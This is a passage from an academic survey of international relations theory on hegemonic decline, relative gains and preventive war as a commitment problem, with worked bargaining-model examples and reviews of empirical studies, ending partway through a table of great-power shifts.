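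Stein (1984) argues in *The hegemon's dilemma* that no hegemon can liberalize world trade by itself, which makes the dilemma worse. It needs followers and has to make concessions to get them, so the trading orders of both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries rested on lopsided bargains that let others discriminate against the hegemon. The United States, which was overtaking Britain, got an even better deal. For most of the nineteenth century it kept high tariffs while Britain removed its own, leaving the British market open to American goods. Krasner notes that Britain lacked the resources to entice or compel the United States to lower its tariffs.

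### When a rival's larger gain is a reason to refuse

How bad the dilemma is depends on how much a government minds others gaining more than it does. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that under anarchy governments mind a great deal, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed the idea in a formula:

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

V is what the state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

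Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, works through a deal that brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the first state, which accepts it by a hair. With k at 0.8 it is worth −3, and the state refuses, giving up a gain of 25 to deny its partner 60. In general, when the partner gains more, the state accepts if

$$k < \frac{V}{W - V}$$

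Lieshout points out that this does not quite fit Grieco's own claim that states will decline deals in which their partners gain more. States will accept such deals if k is low or the gap is small. For example, if k is 1, a state will refuse only when its partner would gain more than twice as much as it would.

Lieshout's better objection is that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state that a common enemy would otherwise destroy will join an alliance even if its partner gains far more from it.

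For a hegemon, however, the formula may understate the worry, because it measures the difference between the two sides' gains, while parity depends on the ratio of their sizes. If the dominant power has 100 and the challenger 40, and a deal gives each of them 10, the formula shows no gap. Yet the challenger has moved from 40 to about 45 per cent of the dominant power's size. To keep the ratio unchanged, the dominant power would have to take 10 for every 4 that went to the challenger, terms that few challengers would accept.

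Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that k, a state's concern about relative gains, depends on the constraints it faces, so there is no need to assume a fixed preference. If states can fight without heavy losses, a partner can turn its larger gain into a successful attack, and cooperation breaks down. If the losses would be so heavy that nobody would use force, a state can safely take its own gain and ignore the gap. On this view, k should be low between nuclear powers. The Cold War fits that prediction badly, since Webb and Krasner note that American leaders gave up exports to keep the Soviet Union from gaining economically or militarily. Perhaps they feared Soviet pressure short of war, or perhaps the lost exports were small enough to matter little.

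Snidal answered in an article the same year that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases. In Lieshout's example, the state that accepts the deal falls 35 units behind its partner but moves 25 ahead of every state outside the deal. If it worries about two outsiders as much as it does about its partner, accepting improves its overall position. But a hegemon with one serious challenger is close to the two-state case, where Snidal agreed that relative gains impede cooperation.

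Some disputes have no absolute gains to share. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the border between China and India, where any land one side holds is land the other does not. Similarly, only one state can be the strongest. Profitable trade cannot fully make up for losing first place if the hegemon values that position for its own sake, but if it values the position for the safety and income it brings, trade and alliances may provide enough of both.

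### American support for recovery after 1945

The United States faced this choice after the Second World War. The occupying powers first limited German industrial output, but the United States abandoned this within about two years as its quarrel with the Soviet Union grew. From 1948 the Marshall Plan sent Western Europe about $13 billion. According to Krasner, the United States preferred free trade but accepted the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions to keep Western Europe and Japan in its sphere of influence. It pressed Britain, however, to give up preferential trade within its empire.

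Webb and Krasner's figures show how far the others caught up. The table gives American output as a multiple of each country's.

| Country | 1953 | 1970 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| West Germany | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Britain | 7.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Soviet Union | 3.2 (1951) | 1.8 | 1.9 (1984) |

Output per head converged even more. The average American produced over nine times as much as the average Japanese in 1953 and 1.4 times as much in 1986. The American share of output in the OECD, the group of rich market economies, fell from 58 to 40 per cent. On any reading of Grieco's formula, Washington's k towards these countries must have been low.

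Webb and Krasner attribute this to the Soviet Union. The countries that opened their economies to each other were also military allies, so growth in one made all of them safer. Washington restricted trade with the Soviet bloc that might speed up the bloc's growth or strengthen its forces, even though American exporters lost business and the allies were angered. It therefore supported a country's growth or tried to slow it depending on which side the country was on.

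This is good evidence against the strictest claim, that a hegemon must hold down every state that is catching up. It is weaker evidence about a true challenger, because no ally came near parity. In 1986 Japan's output was about 36 per cent of America's. Japan and West Germany also had much smaller populations than the United States, so their economies would have stayed well behind even if they had matched American productivity. American leaders had no such assurance when they later pursued engagement with China. Both allies also hosted American troops and relied on American protection. The policy may not have reduced America's relative power much, since Organski and Kugler's phoenix factor suggests that the defeated countries would have largely recovered anyway.

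American tolerance also declined. Between 1980 and 1983, according to OECD figures that Webb and Krasner cite, the share of American manufactured imports under non-tariff restrictions rose from 6 to 13 per cent. By then Japan was challenging American firms in many high-technology industries. But restricting some imports to protect domestic producers is a much milder policy than trying to reverse an ally's rise.

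### Whether order needs a hegemon

If the world economy would collapse without a hegemon, the hegemon could argue that suppressing rising states benefits everyone, including those states. So it matters whether the theory's central claim is true.

Krasner tested the theory on six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, using tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how far trade was concentrated in regional blocs. The theory explained three of them. Trade opened as Britain rose, closed somewhat as Britain declined after 1880, and opened again under American leadership after 1945. The other three periods did not fit. Trade grew before 1914, when Britain was declining. Between the wars the United States had the strongest economy but led the way in restricting trade, with the steep Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. After 1960 American power declined but trade kept growing.

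Krasner's explanation was that past policies create interests that outlive them. British free trade strengthened the bankers of the City of London, who then resisted any change of course, and a century of American tariffs had strengthened industries that wanted more protection. Governments changed direction only after a catastrophe. This explanation makes the theory more realistic, but it weakens the assumption that a hegemon calculates its interests and acts on them. The argument for suppression also depends on that assumption.

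When Webb and Krasner repeated the exercise in 1989, the collapse that the theory predicted had not happened. World trade grew by 6.0 per cent a year in the 1970s, against 4.3 per cent for output, and international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. However, American power had stopped declining in the early 1970s on most measures, so defenders of the theory could argue that the United States was still a hegemon. They could also argue that the effects of decline take time to appear, although Webb and Krasner admit that nobody had studied the delay systematically. With only two hegemons in two centuries and no fixed length for the delay, the theory could be made to fit almost any record.

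Oil provides a more specific case for the theory. The Arab exporters' embargo after the Middle East war of 1967 failed because the United States had spare wells to make up the shortfall. In 1973 it no longer had that spare capacity, and a new embargo worked.

Snidal argued that both strands of the theory must assume that states cannot act collectively, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Suppose a stable order is worth 100 in total and costs 30 to maintain. A hegemon that receives 40 per cent of the benefit will pay for it alone, but not if its share falls to 25 per cent. If two other states receive 20 per cent each, however, the three together gain 65, and each gains by paying 10 provided the others do the same. In a group of three, each state can notice who is not paying and threaten to stop. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*,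 considered Snidal's own argument for such cooperation ill-founded but offered a model that supports its conclusion.

Keohane added a reason for such cooperation to last. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), he set out to explain why self-interested states would want shared rules. His answer, developed in *After Hegemony* (1984), was that rules and institutions make agreements easier to reach and cheating easier to spot. They are hard to create, and a hegemon helps, but once they exist the members have good reason to keep them when the hegemon weakens.

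The newest evidence favours the theory more than these critics would expect. In *Hegemonic Globalization*, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) used some 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020 to measure how closely countries' policies align. They found that hegemons sign a disproportionate number of treaties, and that more treaties between two countries predict more trade later. They also found that two countries with many treaties with the same hegemon trade more with each other than the treaties between them would suggest. Treaty-making has fallen since the early 2000s, by a proportion comparable to the collapses during the world wars. But governments may sign treaties because they already expect to trade more. The study also allows for several hegemons at once, so its findings do not show that the world needs exactly one.

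Broner and colleagues' mathematical model bears more directly on suppression. Each country prefers its own policies but trades more easily with countries whose policies are similar, so a hegemon's large market draws others towards its policies. The hegemon can also threaten to stop trading with any country that refuses to align. Such threats may work against a rising hegemon while it is small. But if the two want sufficiently different policies, the rising power eventually breaks away despite the threats. Its departure can split the trading world into blocs, harming the old hegemon and its allies. If the rising power wants similar policies, however, it can make trade freer still, and suppressing it would forfeit that benefit.

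### Gilpin's options for a hegemon in decline

Gilpin expected every hegemon to face decline eventually, because the cost of defending its position grows faster than its ability to pay. *War and Change in World Politics* describes two broad ways to restore the balance. The hegemon can reduce its costs, or it can find more resources by taxing its people more, extracting more from other states or, best of all, using what it has more efficiently.

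A hegemon can reduce its costs through preventive war, which removes the challenger that is making dominance expensive. Gilpin called this the first and most attractive response to decline. The hegemon can also expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, though expansion brings new commitments. Or it can retrench by abandoning some commitments, sharing others with allies, or making concessions to the challenger. Gilpin thought retrenchment was hard to do well, because allies and rivals may see it as weakness and act on it.

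The list is a problem for premise 4 because most of the options on it are alternatives to attacking. Gilpin did not think those alternatives were easy. Reform at home, for instance, meets resistance from the entrenched interests that Krasner described. But if a government goes to war instead of making politically painful reforms, that does not show the war was necessary.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that a state that has just won a major war has more power than it can comfortably use, and that weaker states fear it will either dominate or abandon them. It can reassure them by accepting rules and institutions that limit how it uses its power, and in return they accept its leadership. The institutions also reduce what any state can gain by being the strongest, so a state that loses one contest does not lose everything. A far-sighted hegemon has reason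 to accept these limits before it declines, because rules it sets while strong may still protect it when it is weak. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at reassuring weaker states this way, since outsiders can watch their decisions being made.

Such institutions may not bind a dominant power very firmly. In August 1971 the United States, without consulting its allies, stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which had been the foundation of the monetary system it built. It also put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports for four months. The allies protested but did not leave NATO or the trading system. They may have stayed because they found American power tolerable, as Ikenberry would say, or because they had no other protection against the nearby Soviet Union.

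Ikenberry's bargain is mainly a way for the strong to make promises to the weak. A hegemon worried about a challenger needs a promise from the challenger, which raises the commitment problem again. Membership in the hegemon's institutions can give the challenger benefits that it would lose by leaving. But a challenger that becomes large enough can build its own institutions. Broner and colleagues find that in recent decades much of the world has shifted its treaty-making away from the United States and towards China.

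## Preventive war as a commitment problem

A hegemon could more safely let a challenger grow if the challenger could bind itself not to use its later strength to take more. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave what became the standard account of why challengers usually cannot do this. The account matters for the case for suppression because it shows how a dominant power might rationally attack a challenger that is neither hostile nor deceitful.

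### Why states fight when they could settle

The political scientist James Fearon began by asking why states fight when they could bargain instead. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war would eventually produce. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. The stronger state can then expect 60 from war and the weaker one 20, so any division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than fighting would.

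Anarchy explains why nothing stops a government from attacking, but not why it would attack when a settlement would do less damage. The usual account of preventive war has the same gap, because while a declining power is considering an attack, the rising power is still weak and has good reason to offer concessions.

Fearon found two explanations for war that work even when leaders are rational. In the first, each side has private information and a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a boast, and proof might have revealed Japan's war plan. The second explanation is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken. According to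 Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, widely used textbooks have since replaced the older view, that states simply seek victory, with the view of war as failed bargaining.

Fearon allowed for a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided. First place in the international hierarchy looks like one of them. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that war over an indivisible prize is in effect a destructive lottery. If one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning the war, both would do better to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the fighting. They don't do this because the loser of the draw would still have an army and could refuse to accept the result, so this is again a commitment problem.

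Powell argues that preventive war happens because the rising state cannot credibly promise to forgo what its later power will let it take. To prevent an attack now, it must offer the declining state at least as much as that state could get by fighting. It cannot concede that much today, so part of the offer must be future concessions. But once the rising state is stronger, it has no reason to make them.

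### One shift, worked through

Suppose a dominant power and a challenger divide a stake worth 1 in every period, such as the revenue from a disputed region. Both value a benefit one period away at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The dominant power has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 50 per cent chance from the next period on. War would cost it 2.

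The calculation needs several assumptions:

- War is final. The winner takes the whole stream for good, and the loser gets nothing.
- The challenger can concede all of today's stake, but cannot hand over future stakes in advance.
- After the shift, the challenger makes the offers and leaves the dominant power only what it could get by fighting, or nothing if fighting would be worth less than nothing.
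- Both sides know all these numbers, and neither minds risk for its own sake.

War now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to the dominant power. If it waits, it gets at most 1 today and then a bargain worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from the next period on. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the dominant power attacks.

In principle, a better deal is possible. A permanent 70–30 split would be worth 7 to the dominant power and 3 to the challenger, which could expect less than 2 from fighting now. After the shift, however, the dominant power would accept a bargain worth 3 to avoid a war, so the challenger could insist on a 30–70 split. Because the dominant power can foresee this, it would not trust the original offer.

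If the dominant power's chance of winning falls only to 78 per cent, a deal exists, because peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 6.22, compared with 6 from war. A deal also exists if the chance falls to 50 per cent but war costs 8. War now is then worth nothing, and even if later terms are also worth nothing, the challenger can still concede today's stake of 1.

In general, let p₀ and p₁ be the dominant power's chances of winning before and after the shift, c its cost of war and δ the discount factor. The dominant power attacks if

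$$\frac{p_0}{1-\delta} - c \;>\; 1 + \delta\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{p_1}{1-\delta} - c\right)$$

This is the same as the condition in Fearon's article, as long as a later war would still be worth something to the dominant power. With a stake of 10 and a cost of 2, a dominant power that starts with an 80 per cent chance of winning attacks if that chance is about to fall by more than roughly 4.4 percentage points.

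Fearon wrote that the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect the rising state to attack it. He gave the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled most of the Gulf's oil could have charged more for it, whatever Saddam Hussein's intentions.

To establish premise 2 of the case for suppression, an advocate therefore has to show only that the challenger will use its strength to get better terms, as nearly every government does, and not that it will turn violent. But the loss from harder bargaining is smaller than the catastrophe that advocates usually have in mind. In the earlier notation, q is close to 100 per cent, while L is the difference between a good bargain and a worse one. Someone who combines the near-certainty of harder bargaining with the enormous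 loss from conquest is confusing two different dangers.

### The terms after the shift

In the example, the challenger takes everything it can after the shift. This assumption makes the cost of war nearly irrelevant. A costlier war makes attacking now less attractive, but it also worsens the terms the dominant power can later get by threatening to fight, so the two effects almost cancel. With a fall from 80 to 50 per cent, peace would become possible only if the cost reached 7, or 70 per cent of the value of everything in dispute.

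Powell's general condition allows a much gentler peace. He asked what the challenger could credibly leave to the dominant power if it kept for itself only what it could get by fighting. Let M be the value that each side can secure by war, with C for the challenger and D for the dominant power, and let B be the value of the whole stream. War is unavoidable if

$$\delta M_C(t+1) - M_C(t) \;>\; B - \left[M_C(t) + M_D(t)\right]$$

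The left side is roughly the increase in what the challenger can take by force. The right side is what the two states together gain by not fighting. If war also reduces the challenger's payoff by 2, its war value in the example rises from 0 to 3, so the left side is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the right side is 10 − 6 = 4. The left side is smaller, so war is avoidable after all, even though the dominant power's chance of winning falls by 30 points.

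The table compares the two assumptions, with the cost of war equal for both sides and the dominant power's initial chance of winning set at 80 per cent.

| Dominant power's chance after the shift | Cost of war to each | Value of war now | Best peace, hard terms later | Best peace, generous terms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2 | 6 | 6.22 | 9.82 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
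| 30% | 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

With generous terms, a 30-point fall leads to war only if fighting costs each side less than about 1.3. Most real cases presumably lie between the two columns, which differ greatly. Institutions, trade and allies may therefore help keep the peace by improving the terms a weakened hegemon can expect, even if they cannot make a promise binding. Fearon noted that the hegemon has a parallel commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse, and it would not need to attack now.

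Assuming that war is final also makes attack look better than it is, because defeated powers recover within about two decades (the phoenix factor). Suppose instead that victory gives the dominant power the whole stake only until the challenger recovers, after which the dominant power is back to a bargain worth 3. Under the hard terms, war is then worthwhile only if the victory lasts at least nine periods. If a period is a year, a victory as thorough as the Allies' over Germany in 1945 would last long enough, but a campaign that set the challenger back five years at the same cost would not.

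Powell described another route to war that does not require a shift in power. If peace depends on deterrence, and deterrence is expensive, a government may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. President Dwight Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into a form of dictatorship. But if the dominant power in the example kept the entire stake and faced no decline, it would prefer war only if it had to spend more than 40 per cent of that stake on deterrence in every period.

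### Bargaining over power itself

In these models, the shift in power is taken as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why the rising state would allow the shift if it is likely to be attacked while still weak. It could scrap a weapon, withdraw troops or stop building battleships, and so never gain the strength that makes its promise worthless.

Chadefaux added this option to a two-period bargaining model. Each offer covers both territory, which the states value, and military resources, which affect only their chances in a war. He proved that with complete information the states never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power would have been. When the rising state hands over military resources today, it reduces what it can demand tomorrow, so the declining state doesn't have to rely on a promise.

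In the example under hard terms, the challenger would have to limit the fall in the dominant power's odds to about 4 points instead of 30. This deal would still be better for the challenger than war now. It would be worth about 4 to the challenger, counting the concession of today's whole stake, whereas war would be worth nothing if the challenger's losses from fighting came to 2. A weak state that understands its position should therefore be willing to stay weaker than it could be.

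Governments sometimes make such deals. Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, the superpowers agreed in 1987 to give up a whole class of missiles, and the Cuban missile crisis ended with an agreement to remove missiles. Fearon's older example is the "compensation" of classical balance-of-power politics, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain too. Chadefaux also mentions that France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914. Germany declared war on France four days later, so a gesture that alters the balance only slightly cannot do much to ease a larger fear.

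Chadefaux named three things that can make these bargains too damaging to accept: third parties, domestic politics and the fungibility of military resources. A challenger that disarms to reassure the hegemon may be exposed to a hostile neighbour. A leader who gives up a popular weapon may lose office. Fungibility is the most serious problem for a hegemon worried about an economic rival, because Chadefaux's basic model assumes that military resources have no use except war. Factories and universities make a country rich as well as strong, so its government will not close them to reassure a foreign power.

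Territory can raise the same difficulty. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and Fearon suggests a main reason was that they believed he would use the islands to press for more. The concession would itself have changed the balance of power. The two countries then fought a costly war that, in Fearon's view, both wanted to avoid.

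These exceptions greatly narrow the case for preventive war but do not refute it. Anyone who claims that a hegemon must attack has to explain why the challenger could not limit its own growth instead. If the challenger agrees to limit its growth under threat of attack, the hegemon is still suppressing it, but without a war.

### When the challenger can arm in secret

A bargain over weapons requires each side to know what the other is building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government chooses, rather than economic growth. If the other side could observe this investment perfectly, peace would hold, because a would-be challenger would expect an attack as soon as it began to arm and so would not begin. If the challenger can hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival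 finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the challenger is arming.

The numbers show how little evidence might be enough. Suppose the dominant power is unsure whether the challenger has a secret programme. If there is one, peace is worth at most 3.7, as before. If there is none, the dominant power keeps its 80 per cent chance, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. War is worth 6 either way. Let m be the probability that the programme exists. The dominant power attacks if

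$$3.7m + 6.4(1-m) < 6, \quad\text{or}\quad m > \frac{0.4}{2.7} \approx 15\%$$

A rational government could therefore attack even when it thought there was an 84 per cent chance that the challenger was doing nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the problem with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, but after years of evasion it could not easily prove this.

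Inspection is then very valuable to both sides. A challenger with nothing to hide can prevent a war by letting inspectors reduce its rival's suspicion from, say, 20 per cent to 10. A programme that an ordinary satellite can find is easier to deter or trade away than one that fits inside a few unmarked buildings.

Hidden aims create a related problem, because a hostile challenger may act friendly until it is strong. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a formal model of reassurance, describes a declining state that adopts limited containment even towards a challenger that cooperates. A hostile challenger then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, these signals are informative enough to keep the declining state from starting a preventive war even when the expected shift in power is large, and such a war is rational only when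 the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

That result is compatible with Fearon's claim that the rising state's motives need not matter, because the two models concern different situations. Fearon assumed that both states want the same stake, so their goals always conflict in his model. If the challenger might be content with the existing order, as power transition theorists think some challengers are, the hegemon has reason to find out before it attacks.

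### Slow decline

Fearon and Powell focused on large, rapid shifts in power. A hegemon more often faces a long decline in which no single year looks dangerous. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), Colin Krainin extended the model to shifts that take many periods and concluded that slow but persistent ones can also cause preventive war.

A gradual shift can add up to more than the challenger can compensate for. Suppose that, under the generous terms and with a war cost of 2 for each side, the dominant power's chance of winning falls by 15 points a period for five periods, from 80 to 5 per cent. A single fall of 15 points would not cause war, since peace could then be worth up to 8.65 to the dominant power, against 6 for war. Over the whole decline, however, the most the challenger can offer is the entire stake for five periods, worth about 4.1 today, followed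 by whatever it can credibly concede afterwards. By then its own war value is 7.5, so it can credibly leave the dominant power 2.5, worth about 1.5 today. The total is about 5.6, which is less than 6, so the dominant power attacks at the start.

For very patient states, the total fall matters more than its speed. Powell's patient case can be extended from one fall to several. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake, and the dominant power's chance of winning falls by a total of Δ, war becomes unavoidable when

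$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a total fall of more than 25 points is enough, whether it takes one period or ten. Powell applied the same reasoning to first-strike advantages. A state that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is also a sudden loss of power. With the same level of destruction, the advantage of striking first would have to exceed 25 points.

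Few governments are patient enough for this calculation to describe them. Leaders who expect to leave office in five years will discount a danger twenty years away, as Levy's point about leaving problems to a successor suggests. The calculation also omits the alternatives to war that a hegemon has time to try when its decline is slow.

Long-range forecasts are also less reliable. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, another formal study, drops the assumption that states know how power will shift and has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. In its model, commitment problems still cause war, though less often than in the standard models. But uncertainty does not necessarily make restraint wise, as Britain's mistaken forecast about Germany in the mid-1930s showed.

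### Decline, motive and the decision to attack

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the strongest military power starts most major wars, and does so when it expects a deep and inevitable decline. The danger is greatest when that power leads in arms but lags in economic strength, population, territory and resources, because it then has no obvious way to recover. Germany's fear of Russia before both world wars is his main modern example.

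Copeland thought the number of great powers also matters. When there are several, a declining state must be markedly stronger than each of the others before it will risk a major war, because defeating one may leave it too weak to face the rest. When there are only two, it may attack even if the two are roughly equal. In the example, a third power increases the losses from war and reduces the value of winning.

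Copeland's theory reverses Organski's expectation that the challenger attacks. It gives less support than it first seems to for the idea that dominant powers suppress rising ones, because Copeland's dominant state is only the one with the strongest forces. Germany in 1914 lacked a hegemon's influence over the rules, and its leaders had less to lose from breaking the existing order than Britain's did.

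Fearon cites Levy's 1987 article for the view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause war by themselves. A government can fear decline and still not attack, or it can start a war for several reasons, of which that fear is only one.

Fearon read 1914 as a commitment problem. Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. However, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would accept Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. On that evidence, fear of decline made them much more willing to risk a war, and misjudgements about what others would do helped to cause one. Historians who follow Fischer give more weight to the German desire for war.

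A government may also have a motive for war that its country does not share. Powell showed that if victory would improve the ruling faction's chance of staying in power, the faction may prefer a large share of what remains after a war to a smaller share of the greater wealth a settlement would preserve. Its members may speak sincerely of national decline even if the war is irrational for the nation. A leader's statement that an attack was necessary is therefore weak evidence that the conditions for preventive war existed.

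### Which shifts make suppression rational

In these models, preventive war is rational for a dominant power when its coming loss of power is large compared with what both sides would save by not fighting. The dominant power must also be able to win now and make the victory last, and the challenger must be unable to limit its own growth in a way the dominant power can verify.

Ordinary economic growth seldom meets all these conditions. It is hard to bargain away, because no government will agree to keep its people poor. But it is hard to reverse by force, as the recovery of defeated great powers shows, and its slow pace leaves time for other measures. A visible weapons programme is easier to stop by force, so the two sides can usually bargain it away under threat of attack. In that case, the models support pressuring the challenger and demanding verified limits more than they support war.

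The case for attack is strongest when a secret project would suddenly change the balance of power and a strike could set it back for a long time. Even then, inspection is better if it can reduce suspicion enough.

The opportunity to attack may be brief, as when a challenger is developing nuclear weapons. Before the challenger has the weapon, an attack may cost the hegemon 2 and prevent a large shift in power. Once the challenger can retaliate against the hegemon's cities, the cost may be 8 or more, and the hegemon does better to accept even poor terms than to fight. The incentive to attack is therefore strongest just before the challenger succeeds, when the hegemon is also most likely to be guessing how close the challenger is.

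## How often dominant powers have attacked rising ones

In the bargaining models, preventive war is possible but fairly rare, because many conditions have to hold at once. Researchers have compared this prediction with several centuries of wars. Their results look contradictory at first, partly because they asked different questions.

### Fear of decline in the datasets

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, wrote that nobody had yet done a general statistical study of the motive. He defined it in measurable terms, counted how often it was present when states fought, and estimated how much it changed the probability of war. He found that it was often present but had no consistent effect on that probability.

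Both findings can be true. Suppose a researcher observes 1,000 pairs of states for a year each, and in 600 of them one side has reason to fear decline. If 12 of those 600 pairs and 8 of the other 400 go to war, fear of decline is present in 60 per cent of the wars, yet the rate of war is 2 per cent with or without it. A historian who read only about the 20 wars would find generals worried about decline in most of them, and might well conclude that this worry caused the wars.

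Governments act on the shift in power they expect, which may differ from the one already under way. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts as a stand-in for what leaders expected. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it. This supports Fearon and Powell's theoretical argument, although the model's forecasts may not match what leaders believed at the time.

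The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement with Lemke. Levy argues that studies of this kind should use several indicators of power instead of one combined index. An index of armies, industry and population tracks gradual growth well but misses sudden jumps. In 1904 Japan feared the completion of Russia's railway across Siberia, the growth of its Pacific fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. The standard indicators do not capture a nuclear reactor or a railway that lets an existing army arrive sooner.

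Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, asked how wars go once they have begun. He studied 103 wars between states since the Napoleonic era, and measured how far the balance had moved in the ten years before each one. If A is the side that lost ground and B the side that gained, his measure is in essence

$$\text{shift} = 1 - \frac{A_2/B_2}{A_1/B_1}$$

where 1 marks the start of the decade and 2 the end. A state that goes from twice its rival's strength to equality scores 0.5. Weisiger found that wars that followed larger shifts were longer, deadlier and more expensive, and more often ended in conquest than in a settlement.

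His explanation is that a state fighting to prevent its decline has little reason to stop before it succeeds, which usually requires an exceptionally large victory. The attack can also make the other side refuse to settle. The attacker claims to be defending itself against a future threat, but the target, which may never have planned any aggression, concludes that the attacker will always be aggressive and demands its unconditional surrender.

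The median war in Weisiger's data lasted about four months, but the tenth of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 per cent of battle deaths. This matters for premise 3 of the case for suppression, which compares the losses from acting now with the losses from waiting. A hegemon that estimated C from the typical war would leave out the wars that caused most of the deaths.

Weisiger's measure is inaccurate for some wars. The Crimean War scores low, although Britain feared what Russia would gain by taking Constantinople, and the war between Vietnam and Cambodia scores high without clear evidence that either side feared decline. More importantly, he examined only wars that happened, so his results cannot show how often a shift in power leads to war.

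In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow extended the list that he and Valentino had compiled, which covers wars since 1648 with at least 1,000 combat deaths and at least one dominant, great or rising power among the combatants. That left 93 or 94 wars (his totals vary slightly) out of roughly 150. He then judged from histories, and sometimes from documents, who started each war and why. Standing, a state's rank in the eyes of others, makes up 58 per cent of the motives he recorded. Security makes up 18 per cent, and fear of a rising rival is only one of several things he counted as security.

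By Lebow's figures, a dominant power started a war about once every ten years, compared with once every 26 years for an ordinary great power. But he found no case of a dominant power starting a war against a rising one. Dominant powers mostly attacked weak or declining states, and when they attacked a great power, they nearly always picked one that looked vulnerable.

Lebow's count of zero depends partly on his definitions. He treats only Spain (until 1658), France (until 1815) and the United States (from the First World War) as dominant, so there was no dominant power for a century after Waterloo. He defines a rising power as a state seeking to become a great power. Russia had been one since 1721, so a German attack meant to stop its growth in 1914 would not count. Neither would an American attack on the Soviet Union in 1946. His count shows that dominant powers did not attack states trying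 to become great powers, but it leaves out attacks on existing great powers, the rivals that worry a hegemon most.

Lebow's categories of motive also overlap. A leader who dreads his country's fall to second place fears for its standing and also has a preventive motive. Lebow says that he favoured other motives over standing in doubtful cases, and he gave security equal weight in 1914 even though he thought standing mattered more. Even so, another historian could assign many of the wars to different motives.

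### Twelve shifts among the great powers

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (2006), by the political scientist Dong Sun Lee, avoids one of the problems in Weisiger's work by starting from shifts in power instead of wars. Lee selected twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 whose relative economic output changed by at least a fifth over about a decade. He kept only pairs in which the declining state's planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in a region. Ten of the twelve pairs went to war, and the declining side attacked in six.

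Lee argued that the declining power's military strategy decides the outcome. In a strategy of attrition, an army wears its enemy down in frontal battles. In a strategy of manoeuvre, it outflanks or breaks through the enemy's line and cuts off the command and supplies behind it, as Germany did to France in 1940.

| Declining side | Rising side | Period | Decliner's strategy | Who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
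| France | Germany | 1860–70 | Manoeuvre | Declining side |
| Japan | Russia | 1880–1904 | Manoeuvre | Declining side |
| Germany | Russia | 1890–1914 | Manoeuvre | Declining side |
| Germany | Soviet Union | 1925–41 | Manoeuvre | Declining side |
| Japan | United States | 1933–41 | Manoeuvre | Declining side |
| Austria-Hungary | Russia | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Declining side |
| France | Germany | 1880–1914 | Attrition | Rising side |
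| Britain | Germany | 1890–1914 | Attrition | Rising side |
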